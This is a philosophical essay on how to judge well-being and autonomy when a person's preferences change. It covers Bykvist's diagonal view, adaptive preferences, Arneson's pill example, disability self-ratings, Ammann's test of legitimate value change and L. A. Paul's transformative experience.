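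We could instead read along the rows and treat a life as worse if the person living it would regret not having another. A simple version of this view starts with the number they would give their own life and, if they would rate another life higher, subtracts the difference. Suppose someone in w1 would give 5 to w1 and 2 to w2, while in w2 they would give 10 to w1 and 5 to w2. They would give their own life 5 either way, but in w2 they would wish they had w1. The regret view scores w1 at 5 and w2 at 5 − 5 = 0, which may seem a sensible way to break the tie.

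But the regret view is also sensitive to lives that the person will never lead. Suppose again that a person would give 0 to w1 and 20 to w2 whichever of them they led. If they led w2, they would also give 100 to a blissful third life, to which they would be indifferent if they led w1. The regret view then scores w1 at 0 − 20 = −20 and w2 at 20 − 80 = −60. It ranks w1 above w2, even though the person would prefer w2 in either life, because in w2 they would long for a better life that may not be available to anyone.

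Bykvist also thinks the grid already takes account of regret. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets that they never wrote a book expressing their best ideas. The regret seems relevant to how well their life is going. But the numbers in the grid represent attitudes to whole lives, so the number this person gives their own life should reflect how they feel about having the career together with the regret.

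McKerlie also suggests that a frustrated preference might make a life worse even if the person feels no regret. But someone who leads their favourite of many possible lives still has a frustrated preference for their second choice over their third, and this can hardly be bad for them. To avoid this problem, we could count only preferences for lives that they rank above their own. Bykvist replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad." We often call missing out a loss, but this can just mean that another life would have been better, and the comparison between the two lives already includes that.

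### The diagonal view

Bykvist's solution is to judge each life only by the attitude that the person would have to it while leading it. These attitudes lie on the diagonal of the grid, from top left to bottom right. If u(i, j) is the attitude held in life i towards life j, then:

w1 is better than w2 if and only if u(1, 1) > u(2, 2)

In Case 4, the diagonal numbers are 0 and 6, so the woman is better off in the city. In Case 5, they are −20 and 20, so w2 is better. In the three-life example, all the diagonal numbers are 2, so the lives are equally good and there is no circle. These answers don't depend on which life the person ends up leading, so the person can use them to decide. Bykvist applies the same idea to prudence, holding that how you would feel about a life when leading it is what matters to the choice.

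The table shows how the main proposals judge five of the grids. The regret column uses the simple version that subtracts the gap.

| Grid (row w1; row w2) | Comparisons alone | Adding columns | Regret | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career (0, −2; 6, 8) | No verdict | Equal | w2, Sweden | w2, Sweden |
| Marriage (−2, 0; 8, 6) | No verdict | Equal | w2, single | w2, single |
| Case 4 (0, −2; 8, 6) | w1 | w1 | w2 | w2 |
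| Case 5 (−20, −20; 20, 20) | Equal | Equal | w2 | w2 |
| Tie on the diagonal (5, 2; 10, 5) | w1 | w1 | w1 | Equal |

The diagonal view requires giving up Dominance. It implies that the city life is better for the woman in Case 4, even though she will think the village life better whether she goes or stays. In the last row of the table, the person would prefer w1 either way, yet on the diagonal view neither life is better. Some people will find this hard to accept. But anyone who wants to keep Dominance has to either explain what is wrong with the judgement in Case 5 or accept that "better for" can form a cycle, and both seem worse than giving up Dominance.

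### Comparing strengths of attitude

The diagonal view compares numbers from different rows, which we didn't need to do to derive the contradiction. The comparison is easy when the attitudes differ in kind. Someone who would love one life and hate the other, as in Cases 4 and 5, is better off in the first, and we needn't measure how much they would love or hate either. It is harder when the person would favour each life if they lived it, as with someone who could become a contented philosopher or a contented fiddler, because we then need to know which life they would favour more while living it.

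Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. We can also define favouring something as preferring it to something one is indifferent to. We would then compare how much the philosopher and the fiddler favour their lives by comparing how strongly each prefers their life to something they are indifferent to. Economists who compare the strength of different selves' preferences need the same kind of comparison, so the diagonal view faces no greater difficulty here than theirs does.

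This reply shows that many rival theories share the problem, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the strength of preferences. An economist who uses only Dominance could also refuse to compare strengths. Bykvist answers that such a theory would be too limited to be useful, because it couldn't rank lives when a person's possible selves disagree. Bricker adds that people's preferences can vary as much within one life as between possible lives. So anyone willing to compare how strongly someone wants things at 20 and at 40 has no special reason to refuse to compare across possible lives. Choosing a common scale for different selves raises further problems, but even without one, the diagonal view can rank a life that the person would favour above one that they wouldn't.

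### Rivals and critics

Bricker had already reached a similar view in 1980. In *Prudence*, a would-be philosopher must choose between his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. As a taxi driver, he would rank life in Wyoming near the bottom. But if he moved there, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would have been driving a taxi. Bricker thinks it prudent to go, because how the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had stayed in New York is irrelevant.

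Unlike Bykvist's theory, Bricker's averages a person's attitudes over time before comparing lives, and it makes no special use of the distinction between favouring and disfavouring. Bricker openly states that, on this theory, a prudent person may fit the world to their preferences or their preferences to the world. This seems harmless in the Wyoming example, but it is less so if a drug or a manipulator changes the preferences. Bykvist notes that Allan Gibbard also discusses cases like the career choice, in an essay on comparing what is good for different people.

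*Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being* (McKerlie 2007) describes three common views about decisions that affect times when we will hold different values. We could take both sets of values into account, rely on our present ones, or judge what happens at the later time by the values we will hold then. The third view resembles the diagonal view. In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), Bykvist agrees with most of McKerlie's points and concedes some of the difficulties McKerlie raises for Bykvist's own theory.

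Bykvist has extended the diagonal view to periods within a life, so that your attitudes at a time determine only how good that time is for you. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, illustrates a more recent objection to this extension with an example from Thomas Nagel. Your young self gives 10 to an adventurous youth and −5 to a quiet old age, while your old self gives −3 to the adventurous youth and 7 to the quiet old age. On the diagonal view, your youth is worth 10 and your old age 7. But if your young self really minds that you will have a quiet old age, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this in judging how well off you are when young.

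Moreno therefore separates two questions. The first is how well off you are in your youth, which is the sum of the row (10 − 5 = 5). The second is how good your youth is for you, which is the sum of the column (10 − 3 = 7). Moreno thinks the diagonal view seems right only because we tend to misread the other numbers. A young person who says they dislike the quiet life may just mean that they would hate to live that way now, and may be happy for their older self to do so. If so, the old person's life doesn't frustrate the young one's attitude, and only the diagonal matters.

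This objection has less force against the diagonal view of possible lives. Your youth and your old age both happen, so what you do at 70 can frustrate a wish you had at 20. But if you become a fiddler in Sweden, the Oxford philosopher you could have been never exists and has no wishes to frustrate. You may still wish you had gone to Oxford, but your attitude to your life in Sweden should already include that wish.

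### When can changing preferences still show improvement?

Economists face the same problem when they use people's preferences to judge an economy that also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's. The rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed, so von Weizsäcker asks what pattern of preference change would allow consistent judgements of improvement.

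In the model, people's tastes depend on what they have consumed, and those tastes eventually stop changing if consumption stays the same. Von Weizsäcker formally defines preferences as "adaptive" if someone who is used to x but prefers y would always still prefer y to x once used to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. Fixed preferences meet this condition, and so do those in the career case. Those in the marriage case don't, because a married person would prefer to be single but, once used to being single, would prefer to be married.

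Von Weizsäcker then defines an improvement sequence as a series of changes, each of which the person prefers given the tastes they have at that point. In the marriage case, you could marry, divorce and marry again, and each step would count as an improvement even though you ended up where you started. If no improvement sequence can return to its starting point, we can consistently say that the end of any such sequence is better than its beginning.

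Adaptive preferences can still form a cycle. In von Weizsäcker's example, which has the same pattern as Bykvist's three lives, a person prefers w3 when in w1, w2 when in w3, and w1 when in w2. Each preference survives the move, so all three are adaptive. To rule out such cycles, von Weizsäcker assumes that small changes in goods or tastes don't overturn a preference, and that people prefer more goods to fewer. The third assumption applies when two sets of tastes rank combinations of two goods differently. If we draw a curve through equally good combinations for each set of tastes, the two curves may cross at most once. With more than two goods, the proof needs a further condition on the steps between combinations.

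Under these assumptions, adaptive preferences never produce a circular improvement sequence. Conversely, if improvement sequences are never circular, and if what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on their initial tastes, then their preferences are adaptive. There is then also a fixed ranking V, which places y above x exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. V looks like an ordinary utility function, but it doesn't change with the person's tastes.

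A simpler proof covers a special case and shows how the result relates to Bykvist's grid. Suppose that strengths of attitude are comparable, and that people value any way of life most when they are used to it. The highest number in each column then lies on the diagonal. If someone leading x prefers y, and moves, then:

u(x, x) < u(x, y) ≤ u(y, y)

The first step holds because they prefer y, and the second because they value y at least as much once they are used to it. So each improvement raises the diagonal number, and a series of improvements can never lead back to its start. For the same reason, Dominance and the diagonal view can't conflict in this special case. They conflict in Case 4 because the woman would value the village at 8 while living in the city but at only 0 while living in the village.

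The result helps less with the choices that began this problem. In the career case, a person leading either life would not count the other as an improvement, so the theory doesn't rank the two lives unless some series of smaller steps connects them. The converse result also assumes that where people end up doesn't depend on the tastes they start with. That assumption seems to fail in the career case, since someone used to either Oxford or Sweden would choose to stay there. Von Weizsäcker accepts that when it fails, people may settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall.

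Von Weizsäcker adds an "Improvement Axiom" to give the ranking weight as a standard of welfare. The axiom is that people prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg finds this plausible for learning to enjoy the piano but doubtful for alcohol and tobacco. Each cigarette may make the next one more attractive, yet a non-smoker who foresees this may not want to start.

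Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify coercion. Suppose someone would willingly go from x to y and then from y to z, but would refuse to go straight from x to z. V ranks z above x, so an official might conclude that the person is mistaken and force z on them at once. But V records only which series of steps the person would accept, and someone forced straight to z has not accepted any of them.

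## Does it matter how a person came to hold their values?

An official who forces people into a new situation has to wait for their tastes to adapt, but a pill could change their tastes first. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagines being married to Sam, close to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace his desires for these things with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so over his lifetime he would get more of what he wants. Would taking the pill make him better off?

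*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, revises the example to test more theories. The pill now gives Arneson one overriding desire, to know more about the world, and he leaves his family and career to read science all day. He would have been very happy without the pill, but with it he has more pleasure, more desire satisfaction and more of anything else that depends on his own attitudes to his life. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, he has accurate beliefs about his life.

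### What each theory implies about the pill

A simple desire-based theory implies that Arneson should take the pill. Under the concurrence requirement, his love for Sam stops counting once he has lost it. The diagonal view also favours the pill if he would favour the new life, while living it, more than he would have favoured the old one. A desire theorist could instead count the abandoned attachments as frustrated, but this only reduces the value of the new life. Suppose the present life is worth 100, the new desires would bring 130, and the frustration of the old ones would subtract 20. The new life would still be better, at 110, and if it weren't, we could imagine a pill whose new desires would bring more.

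John Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for the prospect of more satisfaction. It is hard to see how someone could cherish a husband or wife while being willing to leave them for more satisfaction elsewhere. A defender can reply that some people care more about their own satisfaction than about all their particular attachments together. The essay accepts that the pill may be better for these people, but it disputes that the pill is also better for someone who understands the offer and prefers to refuse.

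The essay explains why it might be worse for that person by appealing to "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but there is no value in creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. One version counts only preferences that will exist whatever we choose. Arneson already loves Sam, but he will have a passion for science only if he takes the pill, so the 130 in the example above is not counted and he compares 100 with −20.

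This gives the right result for those who find the pill repellent, but it also excludes some apparent benefits. Bricker's taxi driver would come to love rodeos if he moved to Wyoming, but on the strictest version, that is no reason for him to go. A compromise is to add the two kinds of reason together, which makes people's attachments harder to replace but not irreplaceable. If the two kinds have equal weight, the pill gains 10 on the ordinary count and loses 120 on the preference-affecting one, so Arneson should refuse it. The pill would be better for him only if the new desires brought more than 240, rather than 130.

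One could also deny that lives with such different desires can be compared. Then the pill would make Arneson neither better nor worse off. The essay on replaceability quotes Arneson's remark that, if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should "be neither glad nor sad, for the friend's sake". But most people would surely be sad, and would have tried to prevent it.

Hedonists have to say that the revised pill is better for Arneson, since it gives him more pleasure. They can explain our reluctance by pointing out that no real pill is so reliable, and that a society in which people changed each other's desires without consent would soon lose its trust and cooperation. But these are reasons not to force the pill on Arneson, and they don't show that it would be bad for him. A hedonist can also say that we judge the life of reading by our present feelings, which Arneson would no longer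 have after taking the pill. This reply is consistent, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks his present love for Sam should count.

An objective-list theorist can easily reject the original pill, because it replaces friendship and philosophy with television. But suppose the pill made Arneson leave Sam for an equally loving family in another country and swap philosophy for equally good work in physics. Arneson would have as much friendship, knowledge and achievement as before. Unless the list includes loyalty or control over one's own character, the theorist has no grounds to object. So if replacing a person's attachments is wrong, the reason must involve the attachments they already have or the way they acquire the new ones.

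### Sour grapes and small mercies

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, which is a preference that has shifted to fit the options a person has. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. Someone who can't afford to travel may set out to enjoy the nearby hills, or may come to think that travel is vulgar. In the second case, they belittle what they can't have, and they don't notice their preference changing.

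The economist Amartya Sen saw adaptation as a problem for any measure of welfare based on desire or contentment. People who live with lasting deprivation may learn to be grateful for very little, so a survey of their satisfaction will understate how badly off they are. Sen cited a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. These figures concern health rather than desire, but they show how much people's reports about themselves can depend on what they have learned to expect.

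Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid men more and promoted only men, and Jayamma did not seem to think this wrong. Nussbaum judges such lives by a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. This avoids relying on Jayamma's contentment, but the judgment then depends mostly on the list. We think her preferences have adapted badly partly because we already think unequal pay is bad for her.

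A preference isn't faulty merely because it fits what is available. A runner with damaged knees who comes to love swimming has adapted sensibly. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. On his account, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not they ever do reflect. The runner would probably endorse the new love of swimming, but the fox in the fable might not endorse its dislike of the grapes if it noticed that it had never tasted them and had called them sour only after failing to reach them.

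According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, some people make an error in reasoning when they adapt, because they change what the reasons behind their preference mean. For example, someone might want a job for the sake of independence, meaning an income of their own. After failing to find one, they might say they prefer being at home because it gives them independence, but now mean freedom from a boss. Using the same word hides that they have dropped their original reason. This would explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences without assuming that having a job is better than staying at home. It doesn't help with someone like Jayamma, who may never have had a different preference.

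### How disabled people rate their lives

The charge of adaptation has had practical consequences for disabled people, many of whom say their lives go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that their average self-rated wellbeing is somewhat below the population's, but not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. Critics suspect that they are content only because they have lowered their standards. If so, their ratings would be weak evidence of how well their lives go.

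In a well-known early study published in 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed within the past year, 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, which was below the comparison group's 3.82 but still above the middle of the scale. The study was small and had no ratings from before the accidents. The paralysed group may have idealised their old lives, since they remembered their past happiness as 4.41, well above the comparison group's 3.32.

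Later studies followed the same people for years. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two national panel surveys. The German panel included 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, with an average of about seven years of data on either side of its onset, and the British panel included 272. Life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little afterwards. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using the British panel, estimated that people recovered 30 to 50 per cent of the initial drop, depending on how severe the disability was.

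The drop didn't disappear in these panels, which is evidence that people don't adapt completely. But the ratings are also much higher than they would be if becoming disabled usually ruined a life. We can't tell from the panels how much of the loss comes from the impairment itself, because disability often arrives together with illness, unemployment and a lower income, and some of the harm comes from how other people treat disabled people. To find out how much loss would remain in a fair society, we would have to compare people's lives in a world very unlike ours, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a world could be arranged in many ways, with different results for the same person.

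An average can also hide how harm is distributed among patients. The encyclopedia entry describes two hypothetical life-saving procedures with disabling side effects. One moderately restricts the movement of a limb in every patient. The other does no harm to 98 per cent but leaves 2 per cent with total paralysis and severe chronic pain. The mean harm could be about the same, yet patients with different attitudes to risk might have good reason to choose differently.

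A rating also doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 before losing her sight and 7 some years afterwards. She may have found new pursuits that are nearly as good as the old ones, she may now use "7" for a life she would once have called a 5, or she may have become easier to please, so that she really is that satisfied, but with less. The last possibility is good for her on a theory that equates welfare with satisfaction, but may not be on an objective-list theory.

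The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that we need an independent reason before treating disabled people's contentment as a distortion. Gay people and women have also had to adapt to societies that put them at a disadvantage, but few would conclude that they are wrong to be glad of who they are. If we distrust only disabled people, we have probably already assumed that disability is bad for them. Barnes defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", like sex or sexual orientation, but makes no such claim about cognitive disability. Her argument is a good reason not to dismiss people's testimony wholesale, but it doesn't establish that the testimony is correct, since someone can sincerely value being disabled without being able to know how their life would otherwise have gone.

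Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, reaches a similar conclusion. Adaptive preferences are usually said to be unreliable because of either a lack of autonomy or a loss of wellbeing. Stramondo argues that neither explanation supports a blanket claim that disabled people's ratings of their own lives are distorted. We would have to examine the particular person and preference.

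*Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own wellbeing from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires, and a preference can fail in only one of these ways. Someone who can't get into a library because it has no ramp may be quite rational to stop wanting to use it, since wanting to would only make them miserable. The council still shouldn't treat their lack of interest as a reason not to build the ramp. The distinction also lets us object to Jayamma's pay without calling her confused about her own life.

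### Which desires survive the facts?

A natural way to sort good desires from bad is to ask which would survive more information. Murphy (1999) quotes Richard Brandt's version, called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly considers the facts relevant to a desire, and the desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. The fox, for example, would lose his contempt for the grapes if he tasted them. Henry Sidgwick had earlier suggested that the person should be able to foresee what satisfying a desire would involve and how it would feel.

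The filter works well when a desire depends on a false belief, but it doesn't exclude the desire produced by Arneson's pill. The man who takes the pill has a new passion for science that rests on no mistake, and he knows what he gave up. This is awkward for a standard that Arneson himself defended in 1990, on which welfare is the satisfaction of a person's idealised preferences about their own life. Voorhoeve examines this standard. Arneson compared its conception of the good to "an empty basket", which each person fills according to their own considered judgements. The pill replaces what the man valued with things that are easier to get.

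The filter is also a poor guide to where a desire came from. If parents frighten a small child into a lifelong devotion to respectability, the adult may learn exactly how it happened and still be devoted. Many harmless desires, on the other hand, might fade if a person thought about the facts for long enough. Someone who thought often and vividly about digestion might stop enjoying dinner, but it would be strange to conclude that dinner had never been good for them.

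### Wanting to have the preferences one has

Arneson would refuse the pill because he wants to go on loving Sam. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin made such preferences central to their accounts of autonomy, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested using them to make choices when one's ordinary preferences are going to change. Someone considering adopting a child, for example, could ask whether they would rather be a person who most values family or one who most values friends and volunteering.

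Voorhoeve makes these preferences part of welfare itself by distinguishing two kinds of preference. A person's limited preferences are between situations in which their tastes and values stay fixed, while their extended preferences also cover which tastes and values to have. Two gourmands may enjoy every dish as much as each other and so have the same limited preferences about food. But if only one of them would gladly exchange a love of fine dining for a love of music, their extended preferences differ.

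Voorhoeve argues that extended preferences matter because people can't have deep commitments without them. A friend enjoys your company, helps you when you need it, and is also prepared to work at remaining fond of you. Someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy would have no such loyalty to any person or cause, and would take the pill without hesitation.

But extended preferences can change too. In Voorhoeve's example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. To measure how far each life satisfies his preferences, we give 1 to the life he ranks highest and 0 to the one he ranks lowest. As an artist, he ranks the life of a successful artist who loves art highest, and that of a struggling artist with a banker's tastes lowest. He is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance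 of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives the banker's life 0.3. If he became a banker, however, he would rank that life highest, so it would score 1.

On the diagonal view, becoming a banker raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1. Helping him remain an artist would then count as worth less to him than turning him into a banker, even though he wants to remain an artist. Alternatively, we could judge both lives by his present preferences. Becoming a banker then lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, but after the change we would have to say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, even though he insists that it would not.

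Voorhoeve thinks that a compromise, averaging Paul's preferences by how long he holds them, fails as well. If Paul is an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, the average implies that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his welfare as a banker, even though he sees no value in them. Voorhoeve therefore proposes that public bodies use a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main endeavours. The list should include whatever generally helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics object that a single list can't fully respect everyone's view of their own good, but if the argument about Paul is right, preference-based measures can't do so either.

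This seems a sensible standard for a government. It gives less guidance on whether Paul himself should go to business school, because the list includes success in his main endeavours and he would have more of that as a banker. Voorhoeve also sets aside changes that result from coercion, oppression, damaged reasoning or unduly narrow circumstances, and says that these might discredit the resulting preferences. So the argument assumes a test of how values arise rather than replacing one.

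### Autonomy when the judge changes too

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) raises the corresponding problem for theories of autonomy. Many of these theories count a preference as autonomous even if it came from family, society or genes, as long as the person would endorse it on reflection. But whether someone endorses a preference depends on their other preferences, and these change. If it is enough to endorse a preference while holding it, an addict who endorses the addiction counts as autonomous. If the person must have endorsed the preference before acquiring it, many ordinary parents don't count as autonomous, because they didn't endorse their current values before having children.

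Pettigrew also asks why second-order preferences should have priority. If I want to eat meat but wish I didn't want to, I could resolve the conflict by changing either desire. Theories of autonomy also often assume a stable self that judges its desires, which is hard to find in a life with many changes of values. We could instead attribute autonomy to each self for as long as its values last, or to the person over a whole life. These two views can conflict, and Pettigrew does not claim to solve the problem.

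When people change themselves on purpose, their endorsement beforehand is at least informative. In an example from *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Hansel is too easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. That wish isn't enough to motivate him, so he successfully undergoes conditioning. His new desire seems to be authentically his own. If an employer had secretly conditioned him in the same way, most people would say the desire wasn't authentically his, even if it felt exactly the same. The two cases differ in who chose the change and why.

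*Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), by the philosopher Connie Rosati, begins from a practical task that faces any being capable of autonomy. We have more desires than we can satisfy, only one life in which to satisfy them, and options that close as we age, so we can't avoid shaping ourselves to some extent. This suggests that we can assess a new preference by asking whether it helps the person manage that task. A passion that leaves room for other pursuits does better on this test than one that rules out everything else. But some people choose a single consuming vocation, and it isn't obvious that they have managed their lives badly.

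### Learning to value something

Hansel knows what he wants to become, but people often have only a vague idea of the value they are trying to acquire. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. A student may take a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in the music she can't yet hear. She can't be going out of love for music, because she doesn't love it, and if she went only for the grade, she would have no reason to keep listening after the exam.

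Callard answers that the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which depend on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The student knows her grasp is imperfect and goes to the class to improve it. On this account, her change of values can be rational even though her old values don't fully justify it and she doesn't yet have the new ones. She also brings about the change herself, by learning, whereas a pill that gave her the same love of music overnight would teach her nothing.

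Aspiration explains why slow changes of this kind seem admirable, but it doesn't cover every value people are glad to have acquired. Someone may fall in love with the sea because a job happened to take them there. It must also be possible to aspire mistakenly. A person may feel strongly that a guru's teaching contains something deep and work for years to grasp it, when there is nothing to grasp. It is hard to tell this person from the music student by their efforts alone.

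### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The researcher Nora Ammann asks how a change of values came about instead of judging the new values. Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, holds that some changes are legitimate and others are not, whatever the new values are. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.

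Daniel and Elsa end up with the same love of jazz, so the value of jazz can't explain the difference between their cases. Ammann proposes that the difference is how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone freely to the first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave.

A third case is less clear. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, shows them a stream of jazz videos. Within weeks they are going to concerts and reading about jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but they didn't set out to change, and the company designed the software mainly to make money. Ammann treats the case as partly legitimate. The workshop paper adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either, so keeping people's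 values fixed would not be a safe default.

Requiring that a person be able to turn back may be too strict. Some worthwhile changes need a period in which a person can't easily stop, as when someone enters a residential treatment programme and hands over their phone and car keys. If they understood this when they agreed to it, the change still seems to be their own. Children are a harder case, since parents and teachers shape their values long before the children can direct the process. Ammann presents the proposal as a starting point and names parenting and education as areas to test it in.

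### A music student and a conspiracy theorist

We can apply these tests to two people whose values change gradually. Ines takes a music class because she thinks she may be missing something. She is bored for months, but by the end of the year she loves string quartets and sees less of the friends she used to play video games with. Callum watches a video about a chemical spill near his town. His feed then shows him one about a cover-up, and later others about a nonexistent worldwide plot to poison the water. A year later, he cares more about exposing the plot than about anything else, and he has dropped most of his friends for people he met online. Both are glad about how they have changed.

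| Test | Ines | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Do the new desires survive the facts? | Yes | The wish to expose the plot doesn't, but the attachment to the group might |
| Did they want these values beforehand? | Yes | No |
| Do they want them now? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they still pursue other things? | Yes | Hardly |
| Did they aspire to the new values? | Yes | Perhaps at first |
| Did they direct the change, and could they stop? | Yes | Less and less |

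Ines passes every test, which is some reason to trust the tests, but Callum's results vary. He does as well as Ines if we ask only whether he wants the values he now has, but he fails if we ask whether he wanted them beforehand. Yet he chose to watch each video, and at each step the next one seemed worth watching. He would have refused to go straight from the first video to his present life, much as von Weizsäcker's consumer might accept a series of small changes but refuse the same changes made all at once.

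Callum may even resemble an aspirant. After the first video, he felt there was something important he didn't yet understand, and he spent long hours trying to understand it. To deny that this was aspiration, we have to say that there was no real good for him to grasp. That may be true, but then we are judging the change by its result rather than by how it happened.

The difference between the tests is clearer if we change the examples. Suppose Callum's feed had led him to a real cover-up, and he had given up the same friends to expose it. He would now keep his desire even if he knew all the facts, but the software would have influenced him in the same way, and he would have been no more able to stop. Now suppose Ines's parents had forced her to practise the violin every day until she loved it. She too would keep her love of music if she knew all the facts, but it would be suspect by Ammann's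 test. A filter for false beliefs and a test of self-direction therefore detect different faults, so a helper who used only one would miss some cases.

Brandt's filter comes close to avoiding the assumption that some values are better than others, since it relies on facts, but it can reject Callum's values only as far as they depend on believing in the plot. Using second-order preferences doesn't require us to rank music above conspiracy theories, but we still have to choose which time's preferences to use, and choosing those Callum had before the first video favors the values he held then. An objective list openly assumes that some values are better than others. The aspiration test also assumes this if aspiration counts only when there is something worth aspiring to.

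Ammann's test requires the fewest assumptions, because we can apply it without deciding whether jazz or string quartets are any good. But we still have to decide which influences weaken a person's control over the change. Ines's teacher chose what she heard and tried to make her share an enthusiasm, and Callum's feed could be described the same way. One difference is that Ines could learn exactly what her teacher was doing and still be moved by the music, while Callum might trust the videos less if he knew that the software had picked them to keep him watching. Even this distinction gives weight to understanding and directing one's own life, which members of a religious order who prize surrender might value less.

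A test of process also leaves part of the original question open. Elsa may get as much from an evening of jazz as Daniel does, even though the cult wronged her by making her love it. The test explains what is wrong with slipping the pill into Arneson's coffee, but it offers a weaker objection if he studies the offer for a year and then takes the pill himself. He has directed the change, though he cannot reverse it. Anyone who thinks the pill would still be bad for him has to appeal to the worth of what he gives up, or to the fact that he loves Sam now.

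## Can one rationally choose an experience that will change one's values?

Even if Arneson studied the offer for a year, interviewed everyone who has taken the pill and learned that they are all delighted with it, he still wouldn't know what it is like to care about science above everything else. L. A. Paul thinks many of life's largest choices put people in this position. She argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make these choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each life they might lead and choosing the one that seems best.

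### Parents and vampires

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) calls an experience epistemically transformative if you have to have it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. A transformative experience, in Paul's strict sense, is both. Emigrating, joining the army and having a child can all be transformative, and the person's values often change because of the new knowledge.

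In Paul's best-known example, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. You have toured castles in Romania and talked to many vampires, including an old friend, and they all recommend it. They add that you can't understand what is good about it until you are one. Paul's main real-life example is parenthood. Suppose you are able to have a child, can afford one and have a willing partner, so that you only have to decide whether you want to. Paul's argument applies to both choices:

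1. To choose rationally, you need the expected value of each option, and for that you need a value for each possible outcome.
2. Much of the value of becoming a parent or a vampire depends on what it would be like for you. Paul calls this part its subjective value.
3. To find an outcome's subjective value, you have to imagine living it.
4. You can't accurately imagine living an outcome unless you have already had an experience of that kind.
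5. You have never been a parent or a vampire.
6. So you don't know the subjective value of becoming one.
7. So you can't work out the expected value of becoming one, or choose rationally on that basis.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew uses a smaller example to show what is missing. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can bet on a coin toss. They win a piece of toast with Vegemite if the coin lands heads and lose £1 if it lands tails.

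value of betting = ½ × U(toast and Vegemite) + ½ × U(losing £1)

They know both probabilities and how much they would mind losing £1, but they can't complete the calculation because they don't know how much they would like the toast. This hardly matters with toast, because a mistake does little harm and is soon over, but nobody can try out parenthood and then give it up.

In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) claims only that you can't rationally decide to become a parent if your decision depends on what you think it would be like for you. Someone who wants a child to have an heir can still choose rationally.

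Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains Paul's view that comparing only the known values isn't enough to decide, because the unknown value of the experience could outweigh them. Suppose the drawbacks you can foresee, such as lost sleep and slower promotion, count 20 against having a child. If being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100 to you, you can't decide from the 20 alone.

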